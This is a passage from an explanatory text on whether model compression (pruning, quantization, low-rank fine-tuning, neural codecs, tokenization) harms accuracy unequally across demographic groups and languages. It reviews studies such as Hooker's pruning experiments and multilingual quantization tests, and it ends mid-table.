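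Later work suggests that the unequal loss of accuracy can be avoided. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reported that large pretrained models, further trained with differential privacy, came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy on four data sets. On medical images, accuracy gaps between demographic groups were no larger for the private models than for non-private ones. The older finding still describes what clipping and noise do to a rare group that a model must learn almost from scratch, but it does not reliably predict their effect on models that have already learned most of what they need from public data.

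### Low-rank fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a large pretrained model to a new task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller data set. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by restricting how the model can change. It leaves each large table of weights W as it is and learns an addition to it,

new weights = W + BA,

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, changing it freely means learning about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can change, much as PCA limits the number of axes in a summary. The capacity claim therefore predicts that LoRA will make the changes that help most examples and leave out those that help only a small group.

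In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), Ding, Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on image models and on language models with 7 billion parameters. They measured the results separately for groups defined by attributes such as gender, race and religion. LoRA widened the gaps between groups in some cases, but there was no consistent pattern, and in many cases it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. One possible reason is that LoRA restricts only the change to the model and keeps the original weights. The model can therefore still use a pattern it learned during pretraining for a small group, even if fine-tuning has no room to add a new one.

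## Experiments that shrink image models

Phones, security cameras and door locks have little memory and power, so developers often train a large network and then shrink it to fit. The shrunken network usually does far better than a small network trained from scratch, as Tran, Kim and colleagues note in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022). Shrinking a network is also a convenient way to test the capacity claim, because the data and the task stay the same while capacity falls. If the claim is right, errors should rise faster for small groups than for everyone else.

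### Removing weights and rounding them

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights that are closest to zero. A weight multiplies a signal on its way through the network, so a weight near zero passes on very little. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network for a while.
2. Rank its weights by size, ignoring plus and minus signs, and set the smallest to zero.
3. Continue training, so that the remaining weights can adjust.
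4. Repeat until the chosen share of the weights is zero.

Small weights are common because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But a small weight is not always an unimportant one, as Good, Lin and colleagues point out in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (2022). Suppose a weight w matters only for people with a certain feature, who make up a share p of the data. Its ideal value for them is 1, and training minimises

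p(1 − w)² + λw²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value is w = p/(p + λ). With λ = 0.01, a feature that 90% of people share gets a weight of 0.99, and one that 1% share gets a weight of 0.5. Each weight matters equally to the people it serves, but magnitude pruning removes the rarer group's weight first.

Quantization keeps the weights but stores them less precisely, usually with 8 bits each instead of 32. Liu, Miao and colleagues describe a common method in *Understanding the Unfairness in Network Quantization* (2025). It takes the largest weight, w_max, and the number of bits, b, and calculates a step size,

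s = w_max / (2^(b−1) − 1).

Quantization then divides every weight by the step size s, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. Multiplying the stored number by s recovers the weight to within half a step. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01 at 8 bits, and a weight of 0.237 comes back as 0.24. At 4 bits the step is about 0.18, and the same weight comes back as 0.18. Any weight smaller than 0.09 in magnitude comes back as zero, so coarse quantization also prunes.

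Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished network. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it.

### Which images change

The experiments that Hooker cited in her 2021 essay began with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019). Networks trained on the same data differ by chance, so the researchers trained 30 for each setting and compared averages. Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy had.

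| Setting | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 76.68% | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit quantization | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit quantization, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |
| 8-bit quantization, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 |

At the study's 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as affected by chance alone. The results for 30% pruning and 16-bit quantization are therefore close to chance, but those for heavy pruning are far beyond it. Some affected classes did better relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

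Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, which is true for networks of similar size but not for networks of similar accuracy. An 8-bit network takes up a quarter of the original space, and pruning 70% of the weights saves at most a similar amount, but the pruning affected 372 classes, compared with 119 for the 8-bit network. Pruning 30% of the weights gave the same overall accuracy as fixed-point quantization and affected fewer classes.

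The damage also depended on how much spare capacity the network had. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected two classes.

To find the individual images behind these changes, the researchers picked out every image for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, this was about 10% of the ImageNet test images. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of all test images.

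In a further study, 85 people examined 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. They judged the official label wrong, or impossible to work out from the picture, for 20.05% of the affected images and 8.90% of the others. Some of what pruned networks lose is therefore label noise, and it does no harm when a network stops reproducing a wrong label. Another 59% of the affected images, compared with 40% of the others, showed several objects, such as a canoe with a paddle, and had more than one reasonable label.

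But 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The labels on such images can be right, and a larger network can learn the difference. The pruned networks therefore lost both noise and real patterns, and the counts of affected classes do not separate the two.

### Blond men and blond women

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, used the same method to study groups of people. They trained an 18-layer network to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. They trained it for 10,000 steps and pruned it every 500 steps between steps 1,000 and 9,000.

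Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network classified as blond, rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. The researchers concluded that compression preserves average performance by sacrificing performance on rare attributes.

Those figures are relative to starting rates that were very different. The next table shows the changes in percentage points, calculated by applying the published increases to the starting rates.

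| Type of error | Men, before and after pruning | Women, before and after pruning | Increase for men | Increase for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive: not blond, classified as blond | 0.93% to 1.39% | 4.12% to 4.38% | 49.5%, or 0.5 points | 6.3%, or 0.3 points |
| False negative: blond, classified as not blond | 62.7% to 67.9% | 19.1% to 26.8% | 8.4%, or 5.3 points | 40.3%, or 7.7 points |
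| All errors | 2.37% to 2.95% | 7.15% to 8.91% | 24.5%, or 0.6 points | 24.7%, or 1.8 points |

The large relative increase in false positives for men amounts to about five more mistakes per thousand men without blond hair. Overall error rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes, but by three times as many percentage points for women as for men. The rate of missed blond hair rose more for women, both proportionally and in percentage points.

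The false positives are also mistakes about one of the largest groups in the data, men who are not blond. The rare group is blond men, and errors about them are false negatives. The unpruned network already missed almost two thirds of blond men. After pruning, it correctly identified about 14% fewer blond men and about 10% fewer blond women, so the rare group did lose more when measured by correct answers. Comparing ratios of accuracies instead of ratios of errors reverses the conclusion, as it did for the two invented models at the start.

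The results for age are more consistent. Error rose from 5.73% to 7.78% for people not labeled young in CelebA, and from 5.17% to 6.24% for people labeled young. False positives and false negatives both rose more for the older group, in both relative terms and percentage points. Among men, error rose from 2.50% to 3.73% for the older group and from 2.28% to 2.46% for the younger one.

Quantization to 8 bits altered the most common answer for about 400 test images, compared with 3,229 at 90% pruning. The images whose answers change include an unusually high share with rare attributes, so Hooker and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect those images first. This doesn't require knowing which group anyone belongs to.

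### Gradients, curvature and the edge of a decision

Tran and colleagues tried to explain why pruning costs some groups more than others. They measure a group's loss under the pruned network minus its loss under the original one. This is a different quantity from excess error. They prove that, for each group,

rise in loss ≤ G × d + ½ × C × d² + smaller terms.

Here d is the distance that pruning moves the network's weights, which grows as more weights are removed. G is the norm, or length, of the group's gradient, and measures how steeply the group's loss changes when the weights move. C is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, and measures how sharply the slope of the loss changes. Doubling d doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

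Small groups tend to have long gradients because, when average-error training reaches its minimum, the gradients of all the groups, weighted by size, sum to zero. In the farm example from the theory section, the best single slope was 0.8. At that slope the gradient is −0.4 for the dry farms and 3.6 for the wet ones, and 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0. There are nine times as many dry farms, so the wet farms' gradient has to be nine times as long to cancel theirs.

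Curvature depends partly on how close a group's examples are to the decision boundary, the point where the network's answer switches. For a yes-or-no question, Tran and colleagues prove a limit on C that includes the average of f(1 − f), where f is the probability the network gives to "yes". The value of f(1 − f) is 0.25 when f is 50% and about 0.01 when f is 99%. A small change to the weights can reverse an answer near 50% but is unlikely to reverse one near 99%.

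The inequality limits how much a group's loss can rise, but it does not show that the loss will rise. A long gradient means that the loss is sensitive to the weights, so pruning may lower it or raise it. For example, pruning the farm model's only weight would take the slope from 0.8 to zero and reduce the wet farms' error, despite their longer gradient.

The evidence that small groups lose accuracy in practice comes mainly from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs on which the researchers trained a network to classify ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the examples, and a mixed category called "Others" made up 7%. As the researchers pruned more weights, accuracy for White faces held steady and then rose, while accuracy for Others fell drastically. The Others group had the largest gradients and the highest curvature, as the theory suggests.

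In this test, however, the network has to identify a person's race, so the groups being compared are also the possible answers. A network that becomes less certain may choose the most common answer, "White", more often, which would raise accuracy for White faces even if the network were no better at recognizing them.

Their remedy is to retrain the network while requiring every group's average loss to equal the overall loss. Constraining the gradients and curvature directly took more than ten times as long to compute. Developers can apply the simpler requirement before pruning, afterwards or both, and the researchers found that retraining the pruned network often worked better than retraining the original.

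They report narrower gaps on several data sets with little loss of accuracy, but one of their tests is less favourable. In a small network that classified ethnicity, with age as the protected attribute, retraining after 90% pruning cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points, but also reduced overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% pruning, retraining widened the gap slightly. Without any remedy, heavier pruning narrowed the gap, from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 at 90%.

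### Light pruning and careful pruning

Good and colleagues removed one possible cause by using data sets in which every class had the same number of examples. They trained 30 networks for each combination of network and data set, and pruned between half and 98% of the weights. To compare classes, they calculated

(accuracy on the class − overall accuracy) / overall accuracy

before and after pruning. Heavy pruning made the weak classes relatively weaker and the strong ones relatively stronger. This effect was larger for smaller networks and for harder tasks, as one would expect if limited capacity were the cause. A shortage of examples for whole classes can't explain it, although some types within each class may still have been rare.

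Light pruning had the opposite effect. Overall accuracy rose and the differences between classes shrank, so removing weights does not always hurt the classes on which a network is least accurate. How the differences are measured also matters. In an example from Good and colleagues, two classes have accuracies of 90% and 70% before pruning and 70% and 50% afterwards. The gap is 20 points both times, but their measure counts the second gap as larger because overall accuracy has fallen.

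The most direct challenge to the CelebA result is *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023). Iofinova and colleagues trained the same type of 18-layer network on the same photographs but pruned it differently. Hooker and colleagues had removed weights layer by layer, whereas Iofinova and colleagues ranked all the weights in the network together, so layers with more expendable weights lost more. They also trained for longer. Their networks that predicted all 40 of CelebA's attributes at once made 100 passes through the data, compared with about 16 in the earlier study. Their pruned networks were at least as accurate as the full one, even with 99% of the weights removed.

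Their main measure of bias is bias amplification,

share of men among people predicted to have an attribute − share of men among people who really have it,

with the calculation reversed for attributes more common among women. If 80% of the people with double chins are men, but men make up 85% of those whom the network classifies as having one, the amplification is 0.05. With 90% to 95% of the weights removed, amplification rose only slightly. Above 95%, it rose more clearly.

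This finding doesn't refute the earlier one, because amplification and differences in error rates are separate measures. Amplification depends on how many people of each sex the network assigns to an attribute, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The networks also differed in how much they had to learn, since Hooker and colleagues trained theirs to predict only blond hair. Iofinova and colleagues found that networks trained on one attribute amplified bias much more than those trained on all 40 (0.15 against 0.04 for oval faces), and that pruning the single-attribute networks made little further difference. An unpruned single-attribute network was about as biased as a network trained on all 40 attributes and pruned by 99.5%.

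Much of the added bias at high levels of pruning came from uncertain predictions. The share of predicted probabilities between 10% and 90% was roughly twice as high in the most heavily pruned network as in the full one. Pruned networks also predicted the rarer answer to each question 81% as often as it occurred, compared with 90% for the full network. Cunningham and Delany found the same kind of underestimation in small decision trees.

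Iofinova and colleagues tested a simple remedy, adjusting the cut-off for each attribute so that the number of positive predictions matched the true number on separate data. The adjustment did not use sex, age or any other group label, but it almost eliminated amplification in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. Those networks had kept most of the information they needed but were using the wrong cut-offs. At 99.5% pruning, the researchers also replaced the 5% most uncertain predictions with human labels, which lowered average amplification by 23%.

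*The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Stoychev and Gunes, 2022) also shows how much the data and the method matter. Compression appeared to widen the gap between men and women on one collection of faces but not on a larger, more varied one. The first collection had only 37 people in its test set, so that result could easily be chance.

### Fewer bits per weight

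Liu and colleagues applied the gradient and curvature analysis to quantization, which rounds weights instead of deleting them. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding step, so the possible damage grows quickly at low precision. They measured how much quantization raised each group's loss and reported the difference between the most and least affected groups. The table gives that difference, multiplied by 100.

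| Bits per weight | UTKFace, rounded after training | UTKFace, rounded during training | UTKFace, rounded after training on balanced data | CIFAR-10, rounded after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Most of the harm appeared between 8 and 4 bits. There was hardly any on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size, so Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to imbalanced data. To test this, they added rotated, enlarged and mirrored copies of the UTKFace training photographs until every ethnic group had 8,108 images, which meant about six versions of each photograph in the Others group.

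In networks trained with simulated rounding, accuracy for Others had fallen from 42% at full precision to 7% at 4 bits. With the extra copies, it fell only from 82% to 80.3%. Most of the improvement was there before quantization, since the copies nearly doubled accuracy at full precision. The shortage of data was therefore a bigger problem than the loss of bits, although quantization made the effects of the shortage worse.

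In *Explaining How Quantization Disparately Skews a Model*, Bellam and Kim (2025) studied the same photographs and traced the harm through the network. Rounding changes the weights and sets many of them to zero. This makes the network's raw scores for the possible answers more alike, which brings the resulting probabilities closer together. Faces already near a decision boundary then cross it, and the Others group has the most of these faces.

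They disagree with Liu and colleagues on two points. When they balanced the training data by discarding examples from the larger groups, the network learned its training images equally well for every group but still did poorly on new faces from the group labeled Others. They think these faces are harder to classify because the faces vary more. Discarding photographs leaves the network less to learn from than adding copies does, so the two results may be compatible. But copies add no new people to the training data, and an improvement as large as the one Liu and colleagues report needs to be replicated.

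The other disagreement is about quantization-aware training. Liu and colleagues found it less fair than rounding after training, while Bellam and Kim found it fairer. Bellam and Kim kept the first and last layers at 8 bits and used a technique to stop weights from jumping back and forth between two rounded values. They also measured the gap in accuracy that remained after quantization, whereas Liu and colleagues measured how unevenly quantization had raised the loss. Liu and colleagues support their finding with a theorem that gives quantization-aware training a higher upper limit on harm, but that doesn't prove it causes more harm.

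Models trained on much larger datasets may react differently to compression. Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024), in *You Never Know*, quantized eight versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in three ways each. They compared results by gender, age, skin tone and race, and found no consistent change in bias. Some models became more biased and others less, but the few statistically significant differences would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests. Quantization generally preserved accuracy in these models, so the study doesn't show what would happen at a precision low enough to reduce it.

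Compression can also reduce gaps between groups. In *Compressed Models Decompress Race Biases*, a 2023 study of face recognition, quantizing with artificial faces reduced the resulting model's racial bias. *FairLRF* (2025) removes parts of a network mainly to make it fairer, and any saving in space is secondary. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) chooses compression settings to meet the user's fairness requirements.

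Results for speech recognition are also mixed. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning widened differences between demographic groups, while distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, narrowed the differences between accents. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question, with results that vary by method, field and group.

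### Compressing the faces themselves

In all these experiments the network shrinks and the photographs stay the same. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, studied neural codecs, which are networks that compress photographs and then rebuild them. Training minimises

distortion + λ × rate,

so the rate-distortion trade-off is the training objective itself. Qiu and colleagues tested nine codecs on faces from four racial groups, reducing every image to 64 by 64 pixels. At the lowest rate, around 0.02 bits per pixel, a whole face gets about 80 bits.

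Standard measures of distortion showed almost no difference between the groups. But as the bit rate fell, reconstructed African faces became lighter, while other groups' faces kept their skin tone. To measure this, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise skin type and applied it to the reconstructed images. Its accuracy dropped sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the rest. Asian faces lost information about eye shape.

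The type of codec influenced which groups were worse off. Diffusion codecs, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, had the largest gaps in skin type and the smallest in eye type. The one codec trained against a second network that tries to spot fakes had the opposite pattern. All the codecs learned from the same photographs, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

Qiu and colleagues retrained the codecs on two racially balanced collections because white people make up more than 70% of CelebA, the first training set. Training on FaceARG reduced the bias at intermediate rates but not at the lowest, while FairFace did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. A codec trained only on African faces still lightened some of them. The researchers suggest that it fitted the most common skin type among African faces. In a related collection, 58% of the African faces have the second-darkest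 of six skin types and 39% have the darkest. A codec trained only on the darkest type reproduced that type much better.

Part of the measured bias came from the classifier. When the researchers blurred the original photographs, it assigned more than 30% of the African faces to skin types uncommon in that group, compared with at most 6% for the other groups. To check whether the lightening was real, they asked people to label the skin types in original and rebuilt pictures. Their accuracy on African faces fell by 32%, a smaller drop than the classifier's. The codecs had therefore changed how people looked in the pictures, and the classifier exaggerated the change.

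Qiu and colleagues point out that separate codecs for people with different features might help minorities most, but few photographs come with the necessary labels. The code would also have to record which codec to use. The six features they studied, including skin type and hair colour, allow up to 960 combinations, so identifying one takes about 10 of the 80 bits available.

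## Experiments that shrink language models

Compression in a language model starts before training, with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that the model processes. Philip Gage published the usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, in 1994 as a way to make computer files smaller, and Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted it for machine translation in 2015. Joining the tokens restores the text, so nothing is lost, but the same sentence becomes many more tokens in some languages than in others.

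### One sentence in two languages

Byte-pair encoding builds its list of tokens, the vocabulary, from a large sample of text:

1. Split the text into single characters or bytes, and treat each one as a token.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often.
3. Join that pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add the new token to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches its chosen size.

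The vocabulary size limits the number of joins, and the algorithm joins the most common pair first. Suppose the sample contains "water is cold" 99 times and the Swahili translation, "maji ni baridi", once. Counting spaces, the sentences have 13 and 14 characters. Every pair of characters in the English sentence occurs 99 times and no pair in the Swahili one occurs more than twice, so the first ten joins are all in the English sentence and can produce the tokens "water", " is" and " cold". If the developer stops there, the tokenizer needs 3 tokens for the English sentence and 14 for the Swahili one. Ten more joins would bring the Swahili sentence down to 3 tokens too.

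The script also matters because many tokenizers start from bytes. A plain Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari letter takes three, so the Hindi version, "पानी ठंडा है", starts as 32 tokens even though it has only 12 characters.

Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Users of languages that need more tokens pay more for the same request when charged by the token, and less of their text fits into the model's limited input. Both are quality-of-service harms, even if the answers are equally good.

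### Fewer weights, worse Swahili

Shrinking a language model may reduce its accuracy more in some languages than in others. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on questions in nine languages. They used Wanda, a pruning method that uses sample text to help choose which weights to delete. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Each question came with a passage, so the test measured how well the model read and answered in each language more than how many facts it had stored.

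Multiple-choice tests hid much of this damage. The researchers picked out the questions that the full model got right both when it wrote an answer and when it chose from four options. For 39% of these questions in Swahili, 50% in Bengali and 12% in English, the pruned model could no longer write the right answer but still chose it from the list.

Pruning usually moved the right answer a few places down the model's ranking rather than removing it. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the simplest way to produce text is to take the most probable one each time. On the questions that the pruned model could answer only by choosing from a list, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. Ten randomly drawn answers included a correct one for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after, although accuracy on the single most probable answer fell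 from 46.9% to 37.8%.

Adding a single worked example to the prompt also cut the loss from pruning, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. The pruned model had therefore kept most of its ability to answer in Swahili but no longer used it reliably. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may help partly by showing what form the answer should take. Their instruction to "answer in a few words" was in English whatever the language of the question, which may have left the pruned model without a clear cue for how to reply.

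Sampling ten answers at random from the pruned model produced a correct one for 59% of the questions it had gotten wrong in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. The researchers suspect that the genuine loss is greater in languages whose text the tokenizer splits awkwardly. Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters lost accuracy on the multiple-choice questions as well, which fits the idea that a small network has less spare capacity. But Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, mostly kept its ability to choose the right option, so the pattern doesn't hold for all small models.

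### Eight languages at four bits

Wanda's sample text was in English, which could explain why compression harmed English performance least. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, avoided this problem by rounding weights to 4 bits with a method that needs no sample text. The test had ten options per question, so guessing would score 10%. The table shows accuracy before and after quantization.

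| Language (script) | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 57.3% to 52.4% | 65.5% to 61.2% | 50.3% to 44.9% | 66.0% to 66.2% |
| Chinese (Chinese) | 39.6% to 39.5% | 54.4% to 50.3% | 44.9% to 36.4% | 61.9% to 58.3% |
| Russian (Cyrillic) | 51.4% to 44.7% | 58.5% to 52.9% | 23.6% to 7.5% | 61.2% to 62.8% |
| Japanese (Japanese) | 49.2% to 44.2% | 59.0% to 53.2% | 34.9% to 27.4% | 59.0% to 55.1% |
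| Arabic (Arabic) | 36.9% to 36.2% | 48.6% to 37.2% | 34.7% to 27.2% | 55.4% to 52.7% |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 49.2% to 44.9% | 56.8% to 52.9% | 1.0% to 0.5% | 3.6% to 1.5% |
| Swahili (Latin) | 35.9% to 30.4% | 49.2% to 42.0% | 11.1% to 1.2% | 29.9% to 23.0% |
| Yoruba (Latin) | 13.3% to 14.3% | 23.0% to 18.2% | 16.3% to 5.6% | 3.6% to 2.4% |

Swahili lost more points than English in all four models. This agrees with the pruning result and cannot be due to an English sample. On average, the seven other languages lost more than English in three of the models and less in the smaller Gemma.

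Otherwise, the table shows no simple ranking. The larger Gemma lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 3.9 in Hindi, less than it lost in English, while the smaller Gemma lost almost nothing in Arabic. Soualhi attributes the smaller Qwen's collapse in Russian partly to a tokenizer that breaks Cyrillic words into many pieces. But the larger Qwen gained 1.6 points in Russian. If the two share a tokenizer, as models in one family usually do, the tokenizer cannot be the whole cause.

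The scores below 10% are weak evidence about the effects of quantization. Qwen scored 1.0% and 3.6% in Hindi before quantization, far worse than guessing, so the models must often have failed to give a valid answer. Soualhi reports that the quantized models often wrote something other than one of the permitted options.

A second test, on everyday physical common sense, suggests that the loss depends on the kind of question. The larger Qwen model lost 1.0 point on questions from Swahili's own cultural setting and 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili. Soualhi suggests that rounding damages the links between Swahili and the mostly English part of the network that does the reasoning, but did not look inside the models to check.

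### Do less common languages lose more?

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 data sets and found no consistent extra loss for the languages with the least training data. Those languages should lose the most if compression removes a model's rarest skills first. The paper did report that compression hurts multilingual ability more than factual knowledge. After 4-bit quantization with a method called GPTQ, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.9% of its score on knowledge tests but 90.1% of its multilingual and cultural score.

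That second comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the gap between the two scores comes from the tests and not the languages. Half of the multilingual and cultural score comes from BBQ, a test of social bias written in English. The other half comes from Global-MMLU-Lite, which has the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. On that test, GPTQ lowered Llama's accuracy in English too, from 69.75% to 62.75%.

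The finding about less common languages also depends on the measure. von Rad and colleagues divided accuracy after compression by accuracy before it. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25%, which keeps the ratio higher for languages that start with low scores. Before compression, Llama averaged 60.3% in ten high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) and 47.5% in five low-resource ones. The last two columns of the table show the ratios calculated after subtracting 25 points from every score.

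| Method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy kept, high-resource | Accuracy kept, low-resource | Kept above guessing, high-resource | Kept above guessing, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 75% | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| Wanda, two of every four weights removed | 54% | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 83% | 79% | 71% | 55% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights removed | 64% | 65% | 38% | 25% |
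| AWQ, 4 bits | 96% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 87% | 92% | 77% | 83% |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 91% | 94% | 85% | 87% |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled to half size | 78% | 74% | 62% | 46% |
| Minitron-Width, distilled to half size | 77% | 75% | 60% | 46% |

With the floor removed, low-resource languages lost a larger share under every pruning and distillation method, and a smaller share under all three kinds of quantization. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives the same result for pruning and distillation, but quantization affected the two sets of languages almost equally. The study therefore supports the simple account, that compression hurts low-resource languages more, for methods that remove parts of the network but not for moderate quantization.

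The comparison leaves out how unequal the model's accuracy was before compression. Llama scored 69.75% in English and 35.25% in Yoruba. Guessing would score about 25%, so any method that halves the network can lower the Yoruba score by only about ten points.

### Rare facts and common facts

Some languages are rare in training data, and so are facts about obscure people and places. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether compression erases rare facts first. They applied 11 methods at various strengths to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which gave 105 combinations per test. The main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, which they divided into common, middling and rare thirds based on the number of views of the Wikipedia page for each question's subject.

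Common facts stayed the most accurate group after mild compression, but they lost proportionally more. The measure was

retention = accuracy after compression / accuracy before it,

and rare facts had a higher retention than common ones in 104 of the 105 combinations. The gap was sometimes wide. Removing 10% to 15% of the blocks, the large repeated units that make up a language model, opened gaps of more than 40 points between the retention of rare and common facts in all three models.

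One objection is that rare facts started with such low scores that they had little to lose. Llama answered 26.0% of all the questions correctly, and common facts were about 30 points ahead of the other two groups, which implies starting scores of roughly 46% for common facts and 16% for the rest. A low starting score can inflate retention because a compressed model sometimes gets right a question that the original got wrong, and a group with more wrong answers has more room for these lucky gains. Suppose two groups of 1,000 questions start with 460 and 160 right answers, and compression loses 40% of the right answers in each and corrects 5% of the wrong ones. The groups end with 303 and 138 right answers, so they retain 66% and 86% of their starting scores, although both lost the same share of their original right answers.

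Wu and colleagues also measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, which leaves out wrong answers that became right by luck. On that measure, common facts lost more than rare ones in 93 of the 105 combinations on PopQA. On a second test, Head-to-Tail, rare facts had higher retention in 82 combinations, but common facts lost a larger share of their originally correct answers in only 48. Lucky gains could therefore account for much of the pattern on Head-to-Tail, but not on PopQA.

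The results for middling facts on PopQA also suggest that something other than low starting accuracy protected the rare facts. Llama's accuracy before compression was about as low on middling facts as on rare ones, so a low start should have protected both equally. But when the researchers removed 5% of its blocks, it lost 38% to 40% of its correct answers on middling and common facts and only 19.1% on rare ones. Perhaps more of the correct answers about obscure subjects were good guesses, such as a country that a surname suggests, and a compressed model can still make such guesses. The study did not test this.

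These results are evidence against the idea that compression removes the rarest knowledge first. But an obscure fact concerns one person or place, whereas a language or dialect affects everything its speakers ask, so a model that loses more facts about celebrities than about village councillors may still work worse for Swahili speakers.

Averages also hid shifts in gender bias in the same study. The researchers measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped pairing of occupation and pronoun. Rounding Llama to 3 bits with one method raised that preference by about 6 points for male pronouns and lowered it by about 4 for female ones, so the overall figure barely changed. The largest shifts, of around 50 points, were for single occupations. Those figures deserve caution because each is based on few sentences and the researchers listed only the most extreme of many.

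### When smaller models help a minority

Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024), in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, tested 18 compressed versions of BERT on three classification tasks and measured accuracy on the group each model classified least accurately. The versions ranged from lightly pruned models to one with 4 million parameters, compared with 109 million in the original. The researchers trained each version on each task in the usual way, to minimize average error, with five random starts.

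On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negative words can mislead the model, worst-group accuracy mostly fell as the models got smaller. It also fell on SCOTUS, where the model must identify the subject of a US Supreme Court opinion and the groups are defined by both the subject and the political direction of the decision. On SCOTUS, distilled models with fewer than six layers got every example in the worst group wrong, as the capacity claim predicts for a model too small for its task.

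On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or neutral, most of the compressed models did better on the worst group than full BERT did, even the one with 4 million parameters. The groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as "Muslim" or "female", not on who wrote it. Gee and colleagues hypothesize that BERT easily overfits this data set, so a smaller model learns features that work better for every group. The large reweighted image networks similarly fit every rare training example but failed on new ones.

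Model size also explained less of the difference in worst-group accuracy than one would expect. DistilBERT and one version of TinyBERT are both distilled from BERT and have 67 million parameters each. DistilBERT had lower worst-group accuracy than this TinyBERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments, but higher on SCOTUS. Worst-group accuracy seems to depend on what a compression method keeps as well as how much it keeps.

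### The text that decides what to keep

Most compression methods for language models take their priorities from calibration data, a small sample of text that the developer runs through the model to see which parts respond. The usual sample is English web text. For each weight, Wanda calculates

score = size of the weight × typical size of the signal that reaches it on the sample,

and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. The invented example below compares three weights, using the root mean square as the typical size of a signal.

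| Weight | Size | Signal on English text | Signal on Swahili text | Score, English sample | Score, sample with 10% Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
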